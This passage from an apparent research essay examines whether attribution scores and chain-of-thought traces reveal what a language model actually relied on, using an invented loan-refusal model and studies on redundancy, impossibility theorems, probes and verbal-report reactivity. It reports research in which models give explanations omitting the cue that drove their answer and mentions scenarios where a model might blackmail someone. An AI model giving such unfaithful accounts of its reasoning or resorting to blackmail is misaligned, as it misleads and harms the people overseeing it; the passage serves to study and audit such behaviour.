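A customer who receives only final answers can still delete the note, rerun the application many times and count the refusals. This estimates the note's total effect on the verdict, but doesn't show when in the reasoning the note had that effect. The estimate is also imprecise. If the true refusal rate is 90% with the note and 85% without it, 100 runs of each version would often fail to reveal the difference, because the sampling error is also about five percentage points.

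## Whether an importance score measures the information a model used

An importance trajectory can test stated reasons only if its scores reflect what the decision depended on. Several objections to this assumption involve situations common in real files, such as two pieces of evidence that each justify the same answer.

### Two sufficient reasons for one refusal

A second invented loan applicant has a poor repayment history (E2) and a note in which a reviewer recommends refusal (E4). The applicant's income and postcode make no difference to the loan decision.

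| Evidence in the file | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| E2 and E4 | 0.97 |
| Only one of them | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Deleting the note lowers the probability of refusal from 0.97 to 0.95, so its leave-one-out score is 0.02. The repayment history gets the same score. The Shapley value averages what the note adds to a file without the history (0.75) and what it adds to a file with it (0.02). Each piece gets 0.385, and the two values add up to the whole difference of 0.77.

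Both calculations are correct. The 0.02 is the relevant number for an applicant who asks whether the bank would have approved the loan if the reviewer had stayed silent, and it means almost certainly not. The 0.385 is a fair share of the credit for the two pieces' combined effect. It doesn't match the effect of any change the bank could make to the file, since removing evidence can only shift the probability by 0.02, 0.75 or 0.77.

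The choice of score affects whether a stated reason looks accurate. If the model's explanation cites the repayment history but not the note, a researcher using leave-one-out scores would conclude that the history had almost no influence and that omitting the note from the explanation was harmless. With Shapley values, the same researcher would conclude that the history mattered and that the explanation omitted an equally important reason.

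The best reply is to report more than one number. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, argue that every successful explanation is built from those two notions. Here, neither piece is necessary for a likely refusal and either is sufficient. A researcher can also calculate how far the pieces depend on each other:

$$0.97 - 0.95 - 0.95 + 0.20 = -0.73$$

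A negative result means that the pieces can replace each other, and a positive one means that they work better together.

Measures of this kind can detect redundancy in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted invented tokens in Portuguese training data, including two interchangeable tokens that each determined the same label. On the redundant cases, an index of interaction between pairs of words scored 0.90 out of 1 at classifying the type of evidence, while a Bayesian method scored 0.30.

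AttriCoT, which deletes each unit of text in turn, is poorly suited to this problem. Wei and colleagues list both its single deletions and its linear equations among its limitations. The same kind of equation, fitted to the single deletions in the loan example, would predict a refusal probability of 0.93 with both pieces deleted, when the true figure is 0.20. The enhanced version also deletes random pairs, but for a file and response with 24 units it would try only 24 of the 276 possible pairs, which gives it about a 9% chance of trying the pair that matters.

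Some researchers think redundant evidence should get a low score. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) worry that crediting every repetition makes it look as if several independent sources supported an answer. Their method, RISE, scores each piece of evidence by the information it provides about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. In their example, someone asks three people the way to a café, and two of them recommend turning left. Sengupta and colleagues want an explanation of the left turn to credit mainly the first of the two. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero, so the first person would get no credit either. Similarly, if the refusal depended only on identical notes from two reviewers, RISE would give everything in the file a score of zero.

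A chain of thought creates more redundancy, because models repeat the evidence as they reason. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had language models judge invented criminal cases. When they removed a fact from the indictment but kept the reasoning, this most affected the sentences that restated the fact. If the loan model has already written "the reviewer recommends refusal", deleting the note leaves its content in the reasoning. The researcher would have to delete the restatements too, which JeaniceK and colleagues suggest but did not have time to try.

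### Prompts the model rarely meets

Deleting text can produce a prompt unlike anything in the model's training. If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the strangeness of the prompt rather than the missing information.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much this matters by removing text in two ways. They kept the 20% of tokens that an importance method ranked highest, then either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They checked how often the chosen tokens preserved the model's prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size.

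One example is the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which a model rated as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty input scored 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gave 0.72, so the two words preserved 0.22 of the 0.28 difference from the empty input, or 79%. When other words filled the gaps, the score was 0.61 and the two words preserved only 39%. They scored higher than 92% of random selections in the first test and 68% in the second.

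Across seven models and four tasks, switching from deletion to replacement changed whether attention weights passed the test in 5 of 28 cases. The worst case was a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its tokens with the most attention beat 86% of random selections under deletion and 43% under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. Deletion usually gave higher scores than replacement on short texts and lower scores on long film reviews.

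Comparison with random deletions also exposes importance scores that are high only because deleting any text does damage. Basu and Chakraborty used their own test and an older benchmark, ERASER, which has no random baseline, to judge reasoning steps from ten recent models. When they measured the damage done by removing the steps, the two tests disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and ERASER's result was the favourable one in 49 of those. Removing random text often did about as much damage as removing the supposedly important text.

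These results are a weaker objection when applied to a loan trajectory. Basu and Chakraborty removed four fifths of the tokens, which leaves fragments. Removing a reviewer's whole note from a loan file leaves one that a bank could easily have received, because many applications have no such note.

Edits to the reasoning are harder to defend. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence of the reasoning with one written by hand or by another model had little effect on these choices. The inserted sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or soon corrected course. When the model itself generated a different sentence at the same point, the effects were much larger, and for some sentences the blackmail or whistleblowing stopped entirely. An unnatural edit can therefore make an important sentence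 look unimportant, or an unimportant one look important.

Replacing text avoids some of these problems, but the researcher has to choose the replacement. The researcher could replace the note with a blank, a note about the filing system, or a note that recommends approval. The note recommending approval would probably change the verdict more than a blank would, because it adds a reason to approve as well as removing a reason to refuse. We can therefore interpret a score only if we know what replaced the original text.

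### When methods disagree

JeaniceK and colleagues used several methods, including resampling and deletion, to find the sentences that mattered most in legal reasoning. They found very little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on different methods.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. It comes from a five-day student project in which the researchers judged the overlap by eye. They also used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter one for deletion, so some of the disagreement may come from the models. Nor is disagreement limited to legal cases. The researchers contrast their result with high agreement in *Thought Anchors*, but the correlation there between resampling and blocking attention averaged only 0.20, as described above.

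JeaniceK and colleagues calculated one correlation, between the attention a sentence received and its importance under resampling. It was 0.23, almost the same as the 0.22 that *Thought Anchors* reported for mathematics. Attention went mostly to recent sentences, whether or not they were important, and most important sentences received less attention than average. The researchers note that their sample may have been too small to tell how weak the link is.

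Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers much smaller than current language models. They found that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that altering the weights for one input at a time does not show that a trained model could produce such weights. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what an explanation is supposed to do.

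Attention weights are a poor substitute for measuring an effect, but they can still be informative. Basu and Chakraborty found that on short film reviews, words such as "gorgeous" scored highly by attention, while "a" and "movie" sometimes scored highly by gradients. Attention also did better than gradients in their tests.

Disagreement between importance methods is common outside language models too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many of these disagreements to choices that researchers rarely state: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which intermediate inputs to pass through, which small changes to try, and what quantity to divide among the features.

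On this view, two methods that differ in any of these choices may both be right, as with the scores of 0.02 and 0.385 for the second applicant. Disagreement is evidence of error only when the methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. For example, if two researchers hold the reasoning fixed and estimate how much deleting the note changes the probability of refusal, and they get 0.02 and 0.30, at least one of them has made a mistake.

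As with AttriCoT, tests that delete the top-ranked text favour methods that themselves measure the effect of removing text, so they can't show which method is best. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that such a method should in theory rank first if the test records changes in probability.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

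Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular scores can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a changed input. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline inputs:

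$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of its features, it gives each feature the score that feature would have on its own. The theorem covers SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

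A complete method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose two models consider only income, and both give a 20% chance of approval at the baseline income and a 70% chance at the applicant's income. Any complete method must give income a score of 0.5 in both models. But the chance of approval might still be rising at the applicant's income in one model and have levelled off in the other, so the score doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help the applicant.

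Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this into a statement about tests. Someone looks only at a feature's score and then decides whether the model has some local behaviour, such as responding to small changes in income. For sufficiently flexible models:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when it exists, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting its absence when it doesn't. A fair coin toss would score 50% on both. In experiments with small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test.

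The theorem covers only complete scores. Gradients are complete for few models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect the effects of sufficiently small changes. Leave-one-out scores are not complete either, since the second loan applicant's scores add up to 0.04 instead of 0.77. Even for complete scores, the theorem limits only what someone can infer from the scores alone, so a researcher can still find out how a model responds by testing enough changed inputs. In one calculation by Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 trials were enough to find out whether a model was sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided that the output could not change too abruptly.

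The loan case is much easier, because the researcher mainly wants to know what happens when a piece of evidence is absent. With two relevant pieces, there are only four files to test, so the researcher should keep those four probabilities instead of replacing them with two Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but their summary goes beyond what Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

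*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the way Shapley values share out credit does not match what people usually want from an explanation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can score zero while irrelevant ones score higher. A score of zero can result from effects that cancel out. For example, if a note raised the chance of refusal by 0.3 in an otherwise empty file and lowered it by 0.3 in a file that contained the repayment history, its average contribution would be zero, even though it mattered in both files.

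*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The proof assumes that there are equally good models that use these features differently. A retrained loan model therefore may not use the same information as its predecessor, but the result is not a reason to give up on studying a single model.

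### Information that is present inside the model

Looking inside the network for the information itself does not necessarily avoid these problems, because a network can encode information without its answer depending on it, much as people can look at information without using it.

Laubrock separates a model's judgment into encoding, in which the network turns the text into an internal representation, and readout, in which it turns that representation into an answer. The scheme extends a model of human judgment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who distinguished how informative cues are from how people use them.

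In the authorship experiments described earlier, models encoded whether a person or an AI had written a text but often gave the opposite answer. They must have treated signs of human writing as signs of AI writing and vice versa, because a general bias towards answering "human" would affect all the texts equally and could not produce this reversal. Laubrock found that post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, made the answers less accurate on average.

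To find where this happened, Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of a model before and after a stage of post-training. In the later half of the network, swapping the states at the question that followed the text transferred the change in the answers, but swapping the states at the words of the text did not. This suggests that the training mainly changed how the model read the representation.

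Post-training can also improve readout. When Laubrock asked models whether negated statements were true, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models, which had not been post-trained, did not use it in their answers. Post-training largely fixed this. In another experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved authorship judgments about newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages.

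A model can use a piece of information even if it misinterprets it. If the loan model treated a clean repayment history as a bad sign, deleting the history would change the verdict, so the history should get a high importance score. A score that gives only the size of the effect would not reveal the mistake. A probe that found the history correctly represented would be misleading, because it would suggest that the model had also interpreted the history correctly.

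How much a model uses what it encodes can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models estimates from several analysts. The models encoded something about the quality of each analyst's methods, but processed plausible and fabricated statistics in nearly the same way. The words presenting one analyst's case had a large effect when that analyst stood alone, but almost none when a majority agreed with the analyst.

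A related test checks whether a model's reasoning activates the same internal concepts as its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on five models in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had each model answer questions directly and then with a chain of thought. To compare the two runs, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal states into features, each ideally corresponding to a single concept. They then removed the features active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

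Removing the shared features as a group usually lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of random other features, even when the researchers matched the size of the edit. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A case with high overlap could therefore have a strong or a weak causal link. Wang and colleagues studied only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the results may not hold when reasoning changes the answer.

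### Three kinds of internal evidence and their controls

A cue can affect a model's answer and also seem to affect its later explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how hard it is to establish the effect on the explanation by examining the network's internals.

Each of the 2,116 test questions came with a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. Without this cue, the three main models chose that option about 22% of the time, and adding the cue raised the share by 64 to 68 percentage points. When Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen the wrong option, two of the three mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4%.

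The models wrote these explanations after answering, and Eftekharizadeh turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the study doesn't test reasoning that leads to an answer. It tests whether a model uses the cue again when it writes the explanation, or only makes up a story that fits the answer. The cue's absence from the explanations can't settle this, because a model might use the cue without naming it.

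Eftekharizadeh considered three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept. For each, he added a specificity control, which matches the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the cue.

| Evidence | What looks favourable | Specificity control |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few parts of the network account for most of the effect | Random parts of the same kind from the same layers |
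| Transport | Copying internal states from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation's word probabilities | States from a run in which the expert endorsed a different option |
| Recoverability | A direction in the internal states identifies the endorsed option, and editing along it has an effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, and a random direction of typical shape |

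Attribution failed first. In the explanations, the parts it selected recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as matched random parts, below the required 2.0, and the effect was also too small relative to its random variation. Earlier work on the answers themselves, with a different cue, had shown that the method could find a large effect. There, 24 of 476 parts recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random parts.

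The shift produced by transport was not evidence that the cue's identity had reached the explanation, although transport had looked more promising at first. Copying states from the original run shifted the measurement by 0.194, but Eftekharizadeh found that copying them from a run with a different endorsed option shifted it by 0.189. Almost any transplanted state would apparently have had this effect. After he corrected a misalignment in token positions, the difference between the two cues was indistinguishable from zero.

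Recoverability was the most demanding test. The direction predicted differences between cues, explaining 94% to 97% of the variation. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the internal state's component along the direction or replaced it with the value for another option. He measured the resulting change in the explanation's next-word probabilities as a fraction of the change caused by swapping the cue in the prompt.

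The largest effect occurred in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction produced 0.28% of the change from a real swap. This effect was statistically clear and larger than that of a random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it with edits of similar size, and Eftekharizadeh had required a share reliably below 50%. A researcher who had compared it only with the random direction would have accepted the result. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the change from a real swap.

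The scrambled direction is an imperfect control because scrambling changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares. The two directions therefore differ in more than the information they carry about the cue. Eftekharizadeh treats the control as a severe test rather than a way to isolate the cue completely.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed. Replacing its cue direction had only about 0.05% of the effect of actually swapping the cue, but this clearly exceeded the effect of both controls. The difference could be due to edit size, since the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. It could also be because swapping the cue changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, as well as which option the expert had endorsed. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both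 qualifications and kept the original criterion.

Despite these failures, the model may still use the cue when it writes explanations. The edits affected one direction at one position, in a layer chosen because the cue was easy to decode there. Choosing a layer this way tends to select early layers near the cue's own words, which may not be where the model uses the cue for its explanation. The model could also have used several positions together or a representation that a single direction can't capture. A failed control therefore means only that the researcher has not established that the model used the cue through the direction, position and layer tested.

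The same logic applies to a simpler score based on deleting text. Suppose removing the reviewer's note lowers the log probability of refusal by 1.5, while removing an equally long note about office opening hours from the same position lowers it by 0.4. The researcher can attribute at most about 1.1 to what the reviewer wrote. The other 0.4 could come from shortening the file or disturbing its layout.

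### Checks for a trajectory

Before using a trajectory to judge stated reasons, a researcher should run several checks:

1. Write down what the score compares: which text was removed, what replaced it, which output the score concerns, and whether the reasoning stayed fixed.
2. Subtract the effect of a neutral edit of the same size in the same place.
3. Repeat the measurement with replacement as well as deletion, and treat conclusions that change as unsettled.
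4. Remove pieces that might substitute for each other together, along with any restatements in the reasoning.
5. Set the thresholds in advance and apply them to new cases. Eftekharizadeh's fourth model showed why: erasing its cue direction had a clear effect in one set of questions, and the effect disappeared in the next.
6. Plant a cue whose effect is known, and check that the trajectory finds it.

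For the loan model, a planted cue might be a sentence in which a branch manager recommends refusal. The researcher would add it to a random half of several hundred files and compare refusal rates between the two halves. The difference gives the cue's average total effect without using an importance score. If a second planted sentence turns out not to affect the refusal rate, its importance score should be close to zero. Planting a pair of interchangeable sentences would show whether the scoring method can handle redundancy.

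Researchers have to measure the effect of a planted cue because a model may not use the cue as intended. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, the classifier treated the planted interchangeable tokens as redundant in every test case. But the expected pattern appeared in only 35% to 38% of cases with a token meant to work alone, and in 3% to 6% of cases with tokens meant to work only together. Without measuring this, the researchers would have blamed the importance methods for missing patterns that the classifier had never learned.

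Some methods recover known causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) used simulated processes to test a tool that traces AI agents' failures. In one simulation, two steps jointly determined the outcome and a third was irrelevant. The tool gave the two important steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step a value of about zero. The total was within 0.001 of the correct figure. But a three-step simulation is far simpler than a language model, so this mainly shows that the calculation works.

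Results inside a language model are less reassuring. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit and checked whether several methods ranked the affected internal features highly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.52 when it removed something. A researcher who tested only with added cues would have missed the near-chance score for removals.

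The planted effect must also match what the trajectory measures. If the manager's sentence raises the refusal rate only by changing the reasoning, a trajectory that holds the reasoning fixed may correctly show almost no direct effect on the verdict. The trajectory should still show that the manager's sentence affected the earlier reasoning sentences that led to the verdict. If it shows no effect anywhere, it has missed a real influence.

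A planted sentence is also easier to detect, because it has a definite location and the researcher can choose one with a strong effect. Eftekharizadeh notes that a bias learned in training may be weaker, spread across more of the network, and not tied to any particular words. For example, a model that has learned a bias against applicants from certain postcodes might respond to a combination of the postcode, the name of a school and the style of an address. Even if a trajectory identified the manager's sentence every time, it could still miss this kind of bias.

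## Whether reporting or measuring changes the decision

A loan officer who has to justify every refusal may start refusing different people. Her justifications could all be true and still be a poor guide to how she decides when nobody asks for them. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) treats reactivity and inaccuracy as separate problems. A report is reactive if giving it changes the process under study, and inaccurate if it leaves out thoughts that occurred or includes thoughts that didn't.

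Suppose that talking through a file makes a loan officer check the repayment history twice and give it more weight. If she then says that the repayment history mattered most, her report is correct, even though it is reactive, meaning that talking changed how she decided. A colleague might decide on a hunch while citing the bank's lending policy as his reason. His report is false, but it isn't reactive if he would have made the same decision in silence.

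Reactivity is less serious when speaking only slows people down than when it changes their decision. Russo and colleagues consider the slowdown harmless in most research because few theories predict exact times for long tasks.

### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

Ericsson and Simon expected that people could think aloud without changing their thinking, provided they only voiced thoughts they already had. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that the meta-analysis found no reactivity from thinking aloud alone. When researchers asked for something extra, such as an explanation, people performed better than they did in silence.

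Even if reporting has no effect on average, it may still affect some tasks. Russo and colleagues had 24 students solve four kinds of problem: anagrams, visual pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices), mental addition of three three-digit numbers, and choices between two gambles. For the gambles, students had to pick the option with the higher expected payoff. For example, a 54% chance of $4.30 is worth $2.32 on average, so it beats a 32% chance of $6.90, which is worth $2.21. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report after each problem.

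Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points, lowered it on addition by 14, and did not significantly change it on the other two tasks. The gain and the loss offset each other, so the overall difference across the four tasks was not significant. A meta-analysis that averages over many tasks could hide effects in the same way. Thinking aloud also slowed people on every task, by 7% to 44%.

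These results only partly fitted Ericsson and Simon's theory. The theory correctly predicted that thinking aloud might slow students down on anagrams without affecting their accuracy. It also allows for the loss on addition, because speaking can interfere when people have to hold several partial results in memory. But the pattern puzzles, which required students to put pictures into words, proved less risky than the theory suggested. The gambles should have been safe, because students were working with numbers they could easily say. Russo and colleagues suggest that students took fewer shortcuts in the tedious multiplication when somebody was listening, but they call this speculative. The size of the effects is uncertain, because there were only six students for each combination of task and condition. Russo and colleagues advised researchers to include a silent control group in each study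 instead of relying on theory.

Accuracy also changed among students who reported their thoughts only after finishing each problem, mostly in the same direction as among those who thought aloud. They knew they would be asked, so they may have worked more carefully or memorised something to say.

The same request can also affect people differently. Double and Birney describe a 2010 study by Fox and Charness in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by an average of 11 IQ points, but not younger adults' scores. Thinking aloud made no difference to mental multiplication, which is close to what the gambles task required. In one of Double and Birney's own experiments, older adults rated their confidence after each puzzle. This helped those who already thought they were good at reasoning and hurt those who didn't, even after the researchers accounted for ability. In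 later experiments, the effect partly disappeared when the question said "likely" instead of "confident".

Giving reasons can change preferences as well as performance. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert ratings than those who only rated them. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and both analysing reasons and evaluating every attribute of every course moved choices away from expert opinion.

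Expert opinion is a questionable standard for judging whether someone chose the right jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude is not in itself evidence of harm, since the new attitude might be better informed. They still expect harm in some cases, because people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. But a change in people's choices is enough to show reactivity, whether or not it harmed them.

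Wilson and Schooler propose that looking for reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are not the best, and that people then base their choices on them. If so, a student who says she chose a jam for its texture may be telling the truth, but texture may have become important only because someone asked her for a reason. Similarly, an officer who must write down grounds for refusal might come to rely on whatever is easiest to put in a letter.

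### Search records can change the search

Researchers can check whether speaking changes a decision by looking at what information people search for. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared verbal transcripts with computer records of the information people acquired. Speaking took extra time but did not change how much information people looked up, the pattern of their search or the accuracy of their judgments. This suggests that speaking does little to alter the decision, but the comparison uses the computer record as the standard, and the tool that makes the record can also change how people decide.

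Mouselab, which hides each piece of information in a box until the pointer enters it, shows how measuring a decision can change it. Researchers found that Mouselab and eye-tracking gave different results on ten measures, including what people chose, when people decided between apartments and between gambles. Opening a box takes longer than moving one's eyes, and people using Mouselab searched more systematically.

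One of the best-known conclusions from Mouselab research is that people under time pressure switch from weighing everything to using shortcuts. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, suspected that having to open boxes caused this switch. In one experiment they left all the information visible, and in another they used standard Mouselab with different time limits. People could weigh and combine all the information extremely quickly, as long as the procedure did not restrict their search. A third experiment found the same with more complex decisions. On this view, people in Mouselab studies used shortcuts under time pressure because they could not open the boxes fast enough.

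Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, tested which feature of the display causes the change. Participants judged which of two fictional cities had more inhabitants, using four cues that differed in how well they predicted population. Some saw the cues in a table of plus and minus signs. Others saw a plain grey map of each city with letters scattered over it, each standing for a cue that the city had. A harder version added 10 to 14 irrelevant letters.

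Adding up weighted cues step by step leads to the same choices as combining them automatically, so Söllner and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone how people decided. They also used decision times and confidence ratings, which should differ between the two processes. People combined cues automatically more often with the table, and used step-by-step strategies more often when they had to search more. Further experiments suggested that the amount of searching mattered, rather than the difference between a table and a map.

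A Mouselab record can therefore accurately list the boxes someone opened and still misrepresent how that person would decide with the same information printed on a sheet of paper. To detect this, researchers have to compare the record with decisions made under another procedure, because checking the record for errors would not reveal the difference.

### How written reasoning can affect a model's answer

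A person who explains a decision aloud could have made it silently. A model's chain of thought can be part of how it decides, because the model computes each later token partly from the reasoning it has already written. The reviewer's note in the loan file can therefore affect the verdict through that reasoning as well as directly. The note might also determine the verdict before the model writes anything, in which case the model only writes reasoning to fit that verdict.

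A real decision can combine these. To see how a researcher might separate them, suppose the loan model refuses 95% of the time with the note in the file and 20% of the time without it. The researcher saves a piece of reasoning from each condition, then pairs each piece with both versions of the file. The table shows the probability of refusal in two invented models.

| File | Saved reasoning | Model A | Model B |
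|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | Written with the note | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| With the note | Written without the note | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The note has the same total effect in both models, 75 percentage points. In model A, most of that effect goes through the reasoning, so the verdict matches whichever paragraph of reasoning the researcher supplies. In model B, the supplied paragraph makes little difference. Model B might have computed the refusal at the start, or it might have used the note again at the end. To tell which, the researcher has to find out when the answer became available, for example by looking for it in the model's internal states before the reasoning begins.

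Researchers could also run a silent control by having the model answer without any reasoning. If the verdict changes, writing out the reasoning affected the decision. Whether this is a problem depends on how the bank uses the model. If the model always reasons before it decides, the writing is part of the process under study. But if the bank normally asks for an immediate verdict and switches reasoning on only for an audit, the auditors will be studying a process the bank doesn't normally use.

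Russo and colleagues argue that researchers should test for reactivity before accuracy, because there is little point in checking a report on a process that reporting has changed. This advice doesn't suit a model that always writes out its reasoning. Such a model uses the changed process to decide about the loan, so the accuracy of its report matters however much the writing changed that process.

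### Changing a written step

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it. Newer studies have examined more closely when the model works out its answer and what each step contributes.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied multi-step arithmetic and found that models computed the intermediate results and the answer as they wrote their reasoning. The models had not worked out the answer when they finished reading the problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the internal computation.

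That conclusion is plausible for arithmetic, where each step depends on the previous result. A loan decision is less constrained, because a model could favour one of the two verdicts as soon as it has read the file, then find support for it in the repayment history.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether the content of individual reasoning steps affects the answer. They gave models lists of facts about invented names, with questions that required two to six lookups. A two-step question might ask for the rival of Dovik's mentor. If the list says that Dovik's mentor is Grunkum and Grunkum's rival is Pelso, the model should write "Grunkum" as its first step and "Pelso" as its answer.

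The researchers then changed one fact, so that Dovik's mentor was Tarlin. The list already included the fact that Tarlin's rival was Wembo. They recorded the model's internal states at the point where it wrote "Tarlin" and copied them into the original run at the point where it had written "Grunkum". If the model used the content of that step, its answer should change to "Wembo". A change to any other name would count only as a disruption, so this test is stricter than one that only checks whether damaging a step lowers accuracy.

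In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted name in 76.9% of 851 attempts at the main layer tested. Copying the same states to random positions had this effect about 11% of the time. Changing the model's internal representation of the original fact in the prompt and letting it rewrite all its reasoning produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. The written steps therefore had nearly as much effect as the facts they were based on.

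The researchers also changed the name in the text of the step and let the model continue. This produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Among the attempts they could match, 111 succeeded only with the text edit and 14 only with the copied states. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 percentage points for two lookups, and fell to 6.6 points for six lookups.

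Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps, because the edit is visible to the model, which may simply reread a transcript that no longer makes sense. But copying internal states could understate the reliance. When researchers replace the states at one layer, the earlier layers at that position still contain the original name, and later tokens can read it from there. If using a step means that changing it would change the answer, text editing tests that more directly. The true figure for these questions may well lie between the two estimates.

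A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps much less. At its most responsive middle layer, 54.8% of copied steps produced the predicted answer. The rate was 68.4% for questions with two lookups and 29.7% for those with six, the longest. The larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. These figures include only questions that the model had originally answered correctly and in the required format, which was 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one, so they don't show how either model uses its steps when it answers incorrectly.

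A step's position can also matter. When researchers corrupted single steps in the reasoning of three model families, steps after roughly the first 70% to 85% had little effect on the answer, and sometimes a negative one. This may be because a model has usually found its answer by then and is only restating or checking it.

Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of the steps written by a Qwen3 model of the same size were consequential in mathematics problems. Their results may differ from these because they used different tasks and asked a different question. They measured how much the chance of a given answer changed when the model added a step. If a model multiplying 17 by 45 is almost certain to write that 7 times 45 is 315, writing that step barely changes the chance of a correct answer. The answer still depends on the step, and would probably be wrong if a researcher changed 315 to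 350.

Both kinds of experiment matter for the loan model. The refusal might depend on a sentence about the missed repayments that the model was bound to write once it had read the reviewer's note. Editing the sentence would show that the refusal depends on it, but not what led the model to write it.

### When the words help but their meaning doesn't

Reasoning can also improve a model's answers even when it doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote a log of the places it had supposedly explored, in the format of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Because A\* follows exact rules, the researchers could check whether each log was valid.

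Models trained on correct logs did better than models trained on solutions alone, but sometimes wrote an invalid log and then gave a correct path. The researchers also trained models on logs swapped between mazes, so that each log was unrelated to its maze. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on unfamiliar types of maze.

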